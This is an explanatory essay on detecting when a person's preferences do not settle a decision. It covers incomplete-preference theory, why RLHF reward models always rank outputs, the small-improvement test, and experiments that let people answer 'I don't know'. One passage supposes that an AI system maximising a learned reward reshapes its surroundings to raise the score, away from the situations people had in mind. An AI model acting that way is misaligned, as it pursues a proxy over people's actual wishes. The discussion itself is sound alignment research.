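# Detecting when a person's preferences do not settle a decision

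## What it means for a preference to be indeterminate

A person's preference between two options is indeterminate when everything she cares about, taken together, neither ranks one above the other nor makes them equally good. Economists call this incompleteness. For example, a patient may have to choose between a treatment that promises a longer life and one that promises a more independent life. Even after she has understood both and thought hard, there may be no fact about which she prefers. Such cases matter to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, because many systems learn what people want from their choices, and these systems produce an answer even when the person doesn't have one.

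Several signs might indicate that a person's preferences do not settle a decision. The person may say they cannot choose, contradict themselves, answer slowly, or change their answer when the question is reworded. The annotators who label training data may disagree, models trained on their labels may make conflicting predictions, or the decision may be unlike anything in the training data. All of these signs can have other causes.

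In one tradition in economics, a preference is whatever a person's choices reveal. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, objects that on this definition people always do what they want, even under threat of violence. The definition also leaves almost no room for a missing preference, since anyone who has to pick will pick something. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, require that the person feel drawn to one option on seeing both, and that the attraction last for a reasonable time and survive irrelevant changes of context. This makes incompleteness testable, but it also counts every fluctuation in that attraction as a missing preference, and they grant that one could instead read the fluctuations as random departures from a complete ranking. It is safer to define a preference as the comparative evaluation behind a choice,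 and to treat the choice as evidence of it.

### One pair of answers, four causes

Suppose a woman can rent either of two flats, one near her work and one near her parents. In the morning she tells the letting agent that she wants the first, and in the evening she says she wants the second. She may be indifferent, meaning that the flats are equally good for her and a small improvement to either, such as a week's free rent, would make her prefer it. Or her answers may contain decision noise, which is random variation around a determinate preference. For example, she could prefer the flat near work but have misspoken in the evening because she was tired.

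A third possibility is preference uncertainty, where her priorities favour one of the flats but she has not yet worked out which. The agent can also be uncertain in this way about a client who knows her own mind. Finally, her preference may be indeterminate. She cares about her time and about her parents, but her priorities do not determine how much of one she should give up for the other.

The agent hears the same two sentences in every case but should respond differently to each. If her answers are noisy, asking again on several days averages out the noise. If she is uncertain, time to reflect or a trial week in each neighbourhood may help her decide. If she is indifferent, the agent can choose the flat with the lower rent. These steps may all fail if her preference is indeterminate, because she has no hidden preference to discover and a slightly lower rent may still not settle the choice.

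### The set-of-utilities model

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual notation, which starts from weak preference. p ≽ q means that p is at least as good as q for the person. She strictly prefers p if p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not, and she is indifferent if both hold. Completeness is the assumption that at least one of p ≽ q and q ≽ p holds for every pair. Without it, it is possible that neither holds. *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012) calls such a pair incomparable.

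Completeness is one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory, in which a person ranks gambles by their average utility. They conceded that a theory without it might be more realistic. Aumann (1962) built a parallel theory that drops it in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He thought completeness, like other axioms of the theory, described people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as a requirement of rationality.

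In the model that grew out of this work, a person has a set U of utility functions where the classical theory gives her one. Each function assigns a number to every outcome, and a gamble gets the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. The rule is unanimity:

p ≽ q if and only if E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U.

If some utility functions in the set U give p a higher expected utility than q and others do the reverse, the person does not rank the pair. If U has only one member, the rule is the same as ordinary expected utility, and the person ranks every pair.

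*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) credits this rule to Aumann, as economists often do, but Evren's account of the history is more exact. Aumann looked for a single utility function that gives p a higher number than q whenever a person strictly prefers p to q. The converse fails, because p can also get the higher number when she has no preference between them. The two-way rule with a set of functions comes from *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001), which derives it from the standard axioms other than completeness. The difference matters for AI because a single function of Aumann's kind is enough for picking an option to which the person prefers nothing else, but, as Evren notes, it can't be used to find out where she is undecided, since it also ranks the options between which she has no preference.

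Bewley's theory, which he first circulated in 1986, attributes indeterminate preferences to indeterminate beliefs. A person has one utility function but a set of probability distributions, and she prefers one gamble to another only if it has the higher expected utility under all of them. Nielsen and Rigotti distinguish indeterminate beliefs from indeterminate tastes with the example of someone who cannot choose between two insurance policies. She may be unsure how likely she is to fall ill, or unsure how much risk she is willing to bear, and information about illness rates helps only with the first. Bewley also assumes what he calls inertia, meaning that the person keeps to the status quo unless she prefers the alternative. Without some assumption of this kind, the theory can rule options out but cannot predict which of the remaining ones a person will take.

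### Two care plans

*Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) describes a patient choosing between two treatments. One is expected to give 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life, the other 15 more years at 90 percent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 quality-adjusted years for the first and 13.5 for the second, but this is only one way to trade length against quality, and the patient need not use it.

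A simpler invented case shows the mechanics. Two care plans for an elderly patient have scores out of ten for health and for autonomy, the patient's freedom to run her own life. Plan A scores (8, 3) and plan B scores (4, 7). If w is the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on autonomy, then

value of A = 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w

value of B = 4w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 3w.

Suppose the patient's values narrow the weight w to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, but no further. Each weight in that range gives one utility function in her set.

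| Weight on health | Plan A | Plan B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | B |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | equal |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | A |

The members disagree, so she does not rank the plans. But a plan C with scores (4, 5) is worth 5 − w, which is less than A is worth at every weight in her range, so she prefers A to C without qualification.

A second patient's weight is exactly 0.5, so both plans are worth 5.5 to her and she is indifferent. Karni and Vierø measure the incompleteness of someone's tastes about a gamble by the range of sure payments that she cannot rank against it. We can compare the two patients in a similar way by holding plan B's health score at 4 and varying its autonomy score. For the first patient, A is better on every weight while B's autonomy score is below about 5.7, and B is better on every weight once the score passes 9. Between those scores she ranks neither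 plan above the other. For the second patient, the interval is a single point, 7. Raising B's autonomy score to 7.1 therefore makes her prefer B but leaves the first patient's choice open, which is the idea behind the small-improvement test.

The range from 0.4 to 0.6 can also represent a doctor's uncertainty about a patient who has a definite weight of, say, 0.57. Cailloux and Destercke describe decision-support methods of this kind, in which the analyst keeps every model of the person that fits her answers so far and counts one option as necessarily preferred only if all of those models rank it higher. The unanimity rule is the same, but the set now describes the observer's ignorance, so further questions can shrink it to a point. Further questions cannot shrink the first patient's set in this way unless they lead her to form a view that she did not have before.

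### Why a reward model always has a score

A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to score outputs by how much people would prefer them. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains an AI system to produce outputs with high scores. In the basic set-up an annotator sees two outputs and has to pick the better one. This is a forced choice: the annotator has no way to answer "neither" or "I cannot tell". The model assigns each output a number r, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two such numbers into a probability of choice:

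P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

The modelled probability that an annotator picks A over B depends only on the difference in their scores, r(A) − r(B). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If annotators pick A in six of ten comparisons, and no other data affect the scores, the fitted difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If they split evenly, it is zero.

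*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) discusses a more general version, the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × expected utility). β ranges from zero, where choice is random, to infinity, where the person always takes the best option. With two options and β equal to 1, the model has the Bradley–Terry form. In both models there is one underlying utility, and every choice of the lower-scoring option counts as noise. The paper therefore lists the assumption of complete preferences among the limits of reward functions.

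A reward model always ranks the two care plans or scores them as equal, because it gives every input a single number. Adding a "cannot choose" button would not by itself fix this. If a developer fits those responses as ties, the two outputs get equal scores, which represent indifference. At its best, a reward model is a function of the kind Aumann studied, which matches the preferences people have and adds a ranking where they have none. To represent a gap in preferences, it would need a different sort of output, such as the intervals or vectors of utilities that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention among the alternatives.

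### Underdefined values

In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) calls values underdefined when people have no strong opinion on something and their opinion can differ greatly with the phrasing. He calls values contradictory when firm opinions conflict, but admits that the line is not clear, because an underdefined case turns into a contradictory one as the conflicting opinions become firmer. Neither term means the same as indeterminate preference. The patient with the two care plans may have firm views about both health and autonomy but no settled view on how much of one to give up for the other, and someone with no strong opinion may simply be indifferent.

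In a reply to Armstrong's post, one reader suggests that much of the apparent mess in people's preferences comes from their inability to foresee and evaluate consequences, and that their preferences would become much more certain if they could live with each option for a while. Many supposed cases of indeterminacy would then be cases of preference uncertainty. This is surely true of some decisions, perhaps including the choice between the flats. But living with an option also changes people. A preference that appears only after a year near one's parents may be a product of that year, so even a firm one does not show that the person's preferences settled the decision beforehand.

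Armstrong adds that new technologies often create situations where old values do not apply, so people have to define new ones, frequently by analogy. An AI system with enough influence could create such situations itself. If it acts to raise a learned score, it will change its surroundings in whatever ways raise the score, and nothing in that process keeps it near the situations people had in mind when they made their comparisons. The concepts in which people expressed their preferences may then stop fitting the world, which alignment researchers call model splintering, but the reward model will still return scores.

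### What a detector has to do

A detector is any rule that uses the available signals to classify a decision as indeterminate or not. If a decision is flagged as indeterminate, a system could ask the person, leave things as they are, or decline to treat its own score as the person's wish.

The rule can fail in two ways. A false alarm flags a decision that the person's preferences do settle. Suppose a patient puts a weight of 0.7 on health and values plan A at 6.5 and plan B at 4.9, but once ticked B because she was tired. A detector that reacts to any inconsistency will flag her choice, and she may wait for treatment while someone asks her a question she could have answered at once. A miss fails to flag an indeterminate decision. A patient whose weight on health ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 then gets whichever plan the fitted scores favour, and her record shows a preference she never had.

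Making a detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms. The right balance depends on how much harm a miss would do, which is much greater when the person cannot reverse the decision. A detector that flags close scores will always flag the indifferent patient. This is a false alarm, but a fairly harmless one, since either plan serves her equally well and the main loss is the chance to let price or convenience decide. The same detector will miss the patient with no ranking if she always chooses by the same habit, such as taking whatever her doctor mentions first, because her consistent answers push the two scores far apart.

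## Why a split choice does not identify its cause

Suppose a hospital offers a patient the two care plans a hundred times, and she picks plan A fifty times. Even this many answers would not identify the cause of the split, because at least four causes could produce the same record.

The patient may be indifferent, with a weight on health of exactly 0.5, and have no reason to pick one plan more often than the other. Or she may have a slight preference that is hard to detect because her choices are noisy. With a weight of 0.51, plan A is worth 5.55 and plan B 5.47. Suppose that each time she chooses, this difference is changed by a random error from a logistic distribution of scale 1, the bell-shaped curve behind the Bradley–Terry formula. She then picks A 52 percent of the time, which we cannot distinguish from 50 percent with a hundred answers.

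Her preference may also have changed. A patient whose weight fell from 0.6 to 0.4 after the first fifty choices would pick A every time before the change and B every time after it. Finally, her preference may be indeterminate, because her values narrow the weight only to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. Each answer then depends on whatever is on her mind, such as a recent fall or a visit from her daughter. Indeterminacy does not imply any particular rate, but if these influences favour each plan equally often, she also picks A half the time.

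Cailloux and Destercke quote the psychologist Amos Tversky, who observed in 1969 that people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, even when nothing suggests that their tastes have changed. Researchers have sometimes treated such a split as a sign of indifference. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) describes a classic 1951 experiment in which Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee assumed that a subject who accepted a bet about half the time was indifferent between accepting and refusing it, and used such bets to calculate the subject's utility for money. Their method would have produced a utility curve even for a subject who had no settled view of those bets.

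The table gives an observation that could, in principle, separate each pair of causes.

| Pair of causes | Further observation | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference or a close call with noise | Many more repetitions | The rate stays at 50% under indifference and settles slightly to one side in a close call |
| Indifference or a changing preference | The order of the answers | Indifference scatters the answers; a change produces long runs |
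| Indifference or indeterminacy | A small improvement to one plan | The indifferent person prefers the improved plan; the other may still rank neither |
| A close call with noise or a changing preference | The order of the answers | Noise scatters the answers; a change produces long runs |
| A close call with noise or indeterminacy | A small improvement to each plan in turn | In a close call, improving the weaker plan reverses the preference; under indeterminacy, neither improvement settles it |
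| A changing preference or indeterminacy | Many repetitions within a day | A preference that changes slowly gives one answer all day; indeterminacy can give both |

Some of these observations are hard to make. The hospital would need about 4,900 answers to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 52 percent from 50 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level. The order of the answers helps only if preferences change slowly. Even if they do, a patient who is indifferent or whose preferences are indeterminate can also produce long runs of the same answer by repeating her previous one.

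### Choice rates and assumptions about noise

Economists usually analyse split choices with random utility models. In these models, a person has one fixed utility for each option. Each time she chooses, noise is added to these utilities, and she picks the option whose noisy utility is higher. The noise averages to zero, so the average difference between two options' noisy utilities equals the difference between their fixed utilities. The analyst wants to know whether this average is positive or negative, but can observe only how often the noisy difference is above or below zero.

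A patient can choose two plans equally often and still prefer one on average. Suppose plan A seems better by about 3 points on half the occasions, and plan B seems better by about 1 point on the other half. The patient picks A half the time, but A is ahead by about 1 point on average. If we swap the two numbers, B is ahead on average, but the patient still picks each plan half the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise can take any form, choice rates reveal no preference between any two options, a result they describe as well known to specialists.

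Their example is a choice between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of winning 20. The person's attitude to risk varies between occasions. She takes the sure payment 60 percent of the time, but when she prefers the gamble, it can be by a much larger margin. Averaged over all occasions, the gamble's utility is higher by about 0.05. An analyst who assumes symmetric noise, meaning that errors of a given size are equally likely in either direction, will wrongly conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

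If the noise in a person's choices is symmetric, she prefers the option she picks more than half the time. Much applied work assumes symmetric noise, as does any reward model that uses the Bradley–Terry formula. But nobody can observe the noise directly, and a study's conclusion can depend on what it assumes about the noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study of risky choices by Buschena and Zilberman (2000) in which the data favoured rivals to expected utility theory if the noise was equal in every choice, but gave no reason to abandon the theory if the noise could vary. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues propose using response times in place of such assumptions.

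Random utility models also cannot detect indeterminacy because, like reward models, they can output only a preference or indifference. Some versions describe a person by a probability distribution over several utility functions, one of which governs each choice. This is the set of utilities from the theory of incomplete preferences, with a probability attached to each member. Suppose the indeterminate patient makes each choice using a weight drawn uniformly from 0.4 to 0.6. A random utility model can fit her choices perfectly, but it will classify her as indifferent because her average weight is 0.5, at which the plans have equal utility.

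Keeping the objectives separate does not identify the cause either. Pareto optimisation discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Plan A is better for health and Plan B is better for autonomy, so both remain whether the patient is indifferent, has indeterminate preferences, or has a weight of 0.7 and clearly prefers A. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) concludes that agents relying on multi-objective optimisation cannot identify options that are neither ranked nor equal. This seems right if the agent has only the scores, but it could also ask the patient a further question.

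### The small-improvement test

The best-known question of this kind involves changing one of the options slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it for preferences to the 1950s. In the most influential example, the philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

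Applied to preferences, the argument has three premises:

1. The person prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. She prefers A+, a slightly improved version of A, to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.

She is therefore not indifferent between A and B. The argument relies on transitivity, because if A were exactly as good for her as B, she would prefer an option to B whenever she preferred it to A.

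We can try this on the care plans by raising A's health score from 8 to 8.5, which makes A worth 3 + 5.5w. For the indifferent patient, A is now worth 5.75 and B is still worth 5.5, so she prefers A. For the patient whose weight ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, A is worth 5.2 and B 5.8 when the weight is 0.4, but A is worth 6.3 and B 5.2 when it is 0.6, so she still ranks neither plan above the other.

If A's health score rises by h, A is at least as good as B when (8 + h)w ≥ 4. At a weight of 0.4, h must be at least 2, which raises A's health score to 10, the top of the scale. Then no weight favours B, and the patient prefers A. The test therefore works only with improvements that are large enough for the patient to notice but too small to settle the choice for someone with no ranking. The tester does not know this upper limit in advance.

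The third premise is also difficult to observe. If the patient picks A+ once in a forced choice, she may prefer it or may have picked it arbitrarily. A tester who doesn't let her decline to choose can only repeat the question and see how often she picks A+.

### What noise does to the test

Suppose the indifferent patient's answers contain logistic noise of scale 1. The improvement puts A ahead by 0.25, which raises the rate at which she picks it from 50 percent to 1/(1 + exp(−0.25)), or about 56 percent. A tester needs about 505 answers from her to have an 80 percent chance of detecting this shift at the 5 percent level, assuming the original rate is known to be 50 percent. If the tester also has to estimate that rate, they need about 1,000 answers to each version of the question. With only fifty answers, the tester would miss the shift more than four times out of five and could easily mistake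 an indifferent patient for an indeterminate one.

No patient would answer the same question 500 times without remembering what she said before, losing interest or changing her mind. A more careful patient would need fewer repetitions because her answers would be less noisy, but the tester doesn't know how noisy a patient's answers are.

The second problem is that an indeterminate person may respond to the improvement, and more repetitions would not solve it. If she tosses a coin whenever she ranks neither plan above the other, her rate stays at 50 percent until the improvement reaches 2. If she instead draws a weight at random from her range each time, she picks the improved plan whenever the weight exceeds 4/8.5 (about 0.47), which happens about 65 percent of the time.

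| Rise in A's health score | Indifferent, logistic noise of scale 1 | Indeterminate, tosses a coin | Indeterminate, draws a weight from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 50% | 65% |
| 1 | 62% | 50% | 78% |
| 1.5 | 68% | 50% | 89% |
| 2 | 73% | 100% | 100% |

The patient who draws a weight responds more strongly than the indifferent one, so a tester who looks for a weak response will miss her. Logistic noise of scale 0.41 around indifference would also produce her 65 percent, but a larger improvement could separate these two patients, since a rise of 2 gives 92 percent with that noise and 100 percent for her. A third patient has a weight of exactly 0.5 but misjudges it by up to 0.1 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. This patient's choice rates match the last column at every size of improvement, so no number of repetitions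 can separate her from the indeterminate patient. They differ only in that 0.5 is the correct weight for the patient who misjudges, while the indeterminate patient has no correct weight within her range.

### Other ways to fail the test

A small improvement can also fail to settle a person's choice because her indifference is not transitive. Suppose she cannot detect differences in value below 0.3 between plans as unlike as A and B. If her weight is 0.5, the improved A is ahead of B by only 0.25, so she has no preference between them. But she prefers the improved A to the original because they differ in only one score, which she can read off. All three premises of the argument hold, although her weight is definite. The philosopher Thomas Raleigh makes the general point that one can instead assume completeness and conclude that transitivity fails. An improvement that doesn't settle the choice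 therefore counts against completeness only if there is an independent reason to keep transitivity.

Larger improvements can overcome thresholds of this kind. A rise of 1.5 puts A ahead by 0.75 for the indifferent patient, well above her threshold, but does not settle the indeterminate patient's preference. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* describes versions of the argument that use much larger improvements as seemingly more promising. However, such improvements could reveal only very wide gaps, and in the care-plan example any improvement above 2 is already too large.

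A tester could also offer the patient trades, once giving her plan A and offering to swap it for a slightly improved B, and another time giving her B and offering a slightly improved A. An indifferent person would accept both offers. A comment on *Why Not Subagents*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an agent that refuses any trade that is worse according to at least one of its utility functions. A patient who followed this rule would refuse both offers, as Bewley's inertia assumption also predicts. But many people dislike giving up what they already have, so they may refuse both offers even if their ranking is complete.

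Another approach is to look for indifference directly. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people choose as many items as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift-card pairs. Anyone who had chosen everything on the menu that counted for payment received a random item from it, which leaves an indifferent person no worse off. People who had chosen only some items could later pick one of those and keep their full cash reward. A model of utility maximisation fitted 100 participants fairly well, and 83 percent of them had at least one indifference. If indifference is this common, a detector that flags every split choice will produce many false alarms. But the analysis assumes complete preferences, and someone who cannot rank two items might also tick both. Adding a pound to one of them and asking again would be a natural next step.

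### What a failed improvement shows

Philosophers disagree about what follows if a tester has ruled out noise and thresholds and the improvement still does not settle the choice. Most of them discuss which option is better, not which one a person prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that two options can be related so that it is rational to prefer either. Someone could then firmly prefer law to music even though neither career is better, and a detector should not flag her decision.

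Raz thinks the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. He also thinks a person has reason to choose either, so both choices are justified. If preferences work the same way, an improvement to one option that fails to settle the choice is the evidence a detector needs, and there is no hidden ranking for the system to find.

Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, denies that options are ever incomparable in value. She argues that some are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, are too different to be equally creative, but neither is more creative than the other. To show that they are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly worse than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with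 him. Chang thinks a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. The care plans show where the argument might fail. B is better than A at every weight in the patient's range if A's health score is 6.6, but not if it is 6.7, so a difference of 0.1 is enough to leave the plans unranked. Chang could reply that the plans are then on a par, and the set-of-utilities model cannot distinguish parity from incomparability.

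Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, people can commit themselves to one and so create a reason to stick with it. A patient who commits to A in this way at her first choice may pick A every time afterwards. A detector based on split choices will then not detect that her preferences did not settle the first choice, although she may have a real preference by the second.

John Broome attributes such cases to vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so one of the three ordinary relations holds between the options, but it is indeterminate which. He also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Suppose the two care plans are incomparable, and we raise A's health score until A is clearly better. Because "better" is vague, some versions of A along the way should be clearly not worse than B but borderline cases of being better. But under Broome's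 collapsing principle, if B is not better than A, and it is not definitely false that A is better than B, then A is better than B, so there can be no such borderline versions.

*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, 2022) gives a counterexample to Broome's principle. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier. By Broome's principle, the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Only some of the crown would then belong to the statue, which is absurd. This undermines Broome's argument against incomparability, but some apparent cases of incomparability may still be cases of vagueness. If so, a detector should report degrees,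 since a yes-or-no flag would draw a sharp line where there is none.

Others hold that the options are always ranked or equal. Donald Regan argues for this from the requirements of practical reason, for one sense of "good". Dorr and colleagues argue for it from language. We readily infer from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's is better, which would be a mistake if the papers could be incomparable. In *Consequences of comparability* they apply the principle to preferences and conclude that all agents, rational or not, have complete preferences.

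The inference about the papers seems valid, but it is weaker evidence about what a patient's values settle. Dorr and colleagues accept that people can define expressions like "at least as strong as" in ways that break their principle. Economists could likewise define ≽ by the unanimity rule. Different weights held by the same patient could then rank the options differently, even if ordinary talk of "preferring" always implies a ranking.

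If a ranking always exists, a person who fails the test may just not know her own ranking. Every flag would then be a false alarm, and the system should help her find out, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the knowledge needed might be impossible to obtain. Wang replies with the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The decision would still seem hard even if he could predict exactly what each choice would lead to. So ignorance of the consequences is not the whole explanation, but he could still be ignorant of his own priorities.

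Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza object to the argument for a different reason, claiming that its two main premises conflict, so nobody should accept both. *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011) replies that changing one premise removes the conflict. If Gustafsson and Espinoza are right, a failed improvement is much weaker evidence of a gap, but this alone would not show that the person has a ranking.

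### Whether behaviour could decide

Incomparability, parity and vagueness are hard to tell apart from choices, because all three allow a person to pick either option and to ignore a small improvement. Ignorance is easier to test. If a patient has a definite weight of 0.57 that she has not yet worked out, time and better information should lead her towards plan A, whichever plan she first leaned towards. If she doesn't move towards A, she may still have a definite weight that she cannot work out. If she does, she may have either discovered her preference or formed it along the way. A tester would have to return her to her original state and see whether she reached the same answer again to find out which.

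A gamble from the philosopher Caspar Hare, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, does not identify the cause of a split choice either. In a version adapted to the care plans, the patient chooses between two gambles on the same coin toss. The first gives her A with half a point more health on heads and B with half a point more autonomy on tails. The second gives her the ordinary B on heads and the ordinary A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, she does not rank the two results. But the first gamble has an expected value of 5.25 + w and the second 5 + w, so the first is better by 0.25 at every weight. The unanimity rule therefore implies that she prefers the first gamble, which is also Hare's answer. An indifferent patient prefers it too, so this preference does not show whether a patient is indifferent or has a gap in her preferences. A patient who has no preference even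 here may be comparing the results of heads and tails separately. That would show how she deals with a gap in her preferences, but not whether the gap is incomparability, parity or vagueness.

A detector can flag the choice between the care plans without settling this dispute, since all sides can accept that some weights consistent with the patient's values favour A and others favour B. The dispute matters more for what the system does next. If she has no ranking to find, asking more questions may only pressure her into producing one, and it would be better to tell her that her values do not settle the choice and let her decide.

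## Letting people say that they cannot choose

The hospital could add a third box to its form, so that a patient who ranks neither care plan above the other can say so. Ticking this box is the most direct signal of an indeterminate preference, but people may also tick it because they lack information, dislike the decision or find the plans equally good. Some people with an indeterminate preference may also leave it empty.

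### Paying for an honest "I don't know"

Economists usually pay subjects according to their answers, because people may not think hard about a question if their answer doesn't affect what they receive. For instance, someone who picks gamble A over gamble B may get to play A. It is harder to pay for "I don't know". If subjects earn nothing for this answer, they will avoid it even when it is true. If the experimenter responds to it by picking a gamble at random, some subjects will give it because they want the random pick.

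People may have a good reason to want a coin toss to choose for them. Suppose a subject can bet on red or on black, and a ball is then drawn from an urn that holds both colours in unknown proportions. If she tosses a fair coin to pick her colour, she wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. She may like knowing the odds, in which case she has a definite preference for the coin toss over either bet.

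Nielsen and Rigotti avoided this problem by never paying subjects for the comparisons they had answered. They told subjects that an algorithm would learn from their answers which gambles they liked, then choose for them in a decision they had not seen. The algorithm used rankings and ties, but "I don't know" answers had no effect on it. Subjects therefore had a reason to answer when they knew their preference and to say "I don't know" when a guess might lead the algorithm to choose badly for them.

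One version of the algorithm fitted a utility function with a single parameter for risk aversion and used it to predict the subject's choice between two fixed gambles, so it ultimately forced a complete ranking on her. Another version started with a list of ten random gambles. Each time the subject ranked a gamble above a reference gamble, the algorithm replaced one of the ten with a gamble that paid slightly more than the one she preferred. At the end she received either the reference gamble or one from the list. This version never filled in a ranking that she did not give, but a subject who believed that the list started with excellent gambles would do best to rank nothing above the reference.

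Neither version makes answering honestly the best choice for every possible subject. But subjects said "I don't know" in 2.6 percent of comparisons under one version and 2.7 percent under the other, so they probably did not try to exploit either. Requiring subjects to read a technical explanation may have mattered more than the choice of version. When everyone had to read it, 31 percent said "I don't know" at least once, compared with 41 percent when reading it was optional, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

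### How often people used the answer

More than 1,300 people took part online, 639 of them in the main experiment. Each gamble paid one amount if Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another amount if it was not. Subjects compared 25 gambles with a reference gamble that paid $11 for a verb and $9 otherwise, and then with one that paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. In each comparison they could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them. They also answered a forced version of all 50 questions, in which they had to rank one gamble higher.

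In the free version, 39 percent of subjects said at least once that they did not know, but this answer was given in only about 3 percent of all comparisons. Those who gave it did so 3.3 times in 50 on average, and nobody did so more than 17 times. A detector based on this answer would therefore flag very few choices between simple gambles. It might flag more choices between care plans, since the gambles involve only money and one probability.

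Subjects seemed to distinguish "I don't know" from indifference. When they compared a reference gamble with itself, 93 percent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 percent said they did not know. The gambles they ranked the same as the $14 reference gamble were also closer to it, on average, than those they could not rank. The average distances were 6.0 and 9.2, measured by plotting each gamble as a point with its two payoffs as coordinates.

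The set-of-utilities model predicts this pattern. Take the patient whose weight on health ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, and two plans whose health scores differ by Δh and whose autonomy scores differ by Δa. At a weight of 0.5, their values differ by (Δh + Δa)/2. Moving the weight to either end of her range changes this difference by 0.1 × |Δh − Δa|, so she ranks neither plan higher when

|Δh + Δa| / 2 < 0.1 × |Δh − Δa|.

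For plans A and B, Δh is 4 and Δa is −4, so the right-hand side is 0.8. For two more similar plans, with scores of (6, 5) and (5, 6), it is 0.2. When the plans differ more in kind, she may be unable to rank them despite a larger gap in average value. This pattern helps to rule out indifference, but not preference uncertainty, because a range of weights can also represent that uncertainty.

### Missing information

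Nielsen and Rigotti also gave 200 new subjects some gambles in which symbols hid payoffs. Subjects knew only that each symbol stood for an amount between $0 and $20. When both gambles paid $14 for a non-verb but had different symbols for a verb, 36 percent said they did not know how they ranked them. When the payoffs were long arithmetic expressions containing the symbols, about half said this. Of these subjects, 76 percent gave that answer at least once.

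Nielsen and Rigotti think the rise from 39 to 76 percent suggests that more complicated decisions would reveal more incompleteness. But anyone who likes money could have ranked the two $14 gambles as soon as she saw the missing amounts. These subjects lacked information, and they reported this with the same answer that other subjects may have used to report a missing preference. A patient who ticks the hospital's third box may also just want to know more about the side effects.

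In the main experiment, the obvious thing to be unsure about was the chance of a verb, and 47 percent of subjects were unsure of their estimate. Of these, 43 percent said "I don't know" to at least one comparison, compared with 36 percent of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti told about 300 new subjects that the chance was exactly one third or exactly one half, 37 percent still said "I don't know". They conclude that these responses mostly reflect imprecise tastes, meaning that subjects had not settled how much risk they wanted to take.

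This seems right about the odds. But subjects could also have had a definite attitude to risk without being sure what it was. Nielsen and Rigotti asked the subjects who had used the answer why they had done so, and 75 percent said that they did not know which gamble they preferred, which fits both explanations.

### Waiting, tossing a coin and giving a range

Other experiments look for missing preferences by letting people avoid choosing. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed students menus of up to five headsets with similar prices but different features. Some students had to choose from every menu, while others could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, each student made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had put off that choice lost £1 in one experiment and 50p in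 another, and those who switched to a different headset lost more.

About 35 percent of the students who could wait did so at least once, and those students waited at nearly half of the menus. Some may have waited to get more information. Students in the £1 experiment could try out the headsets before their final choice, while those in the 50p experiment learned nothing new. Students waited about as often in both experiments, which suggests that information was not the main reason, although the lower price of waiting in the 50p experiment could have hidden the effect of information.

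The £1 experiment also included menus with only one headset, where there was nothing to decide and waiting could only cost money. 58 students waited at one or more of these menus. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded them because it was unclear what their other deferrals meant, which left 86 students in the group that could wait. If so many people put off a decision with only one option, a detector that treats every delay as a missing preference will produce many false alarms.

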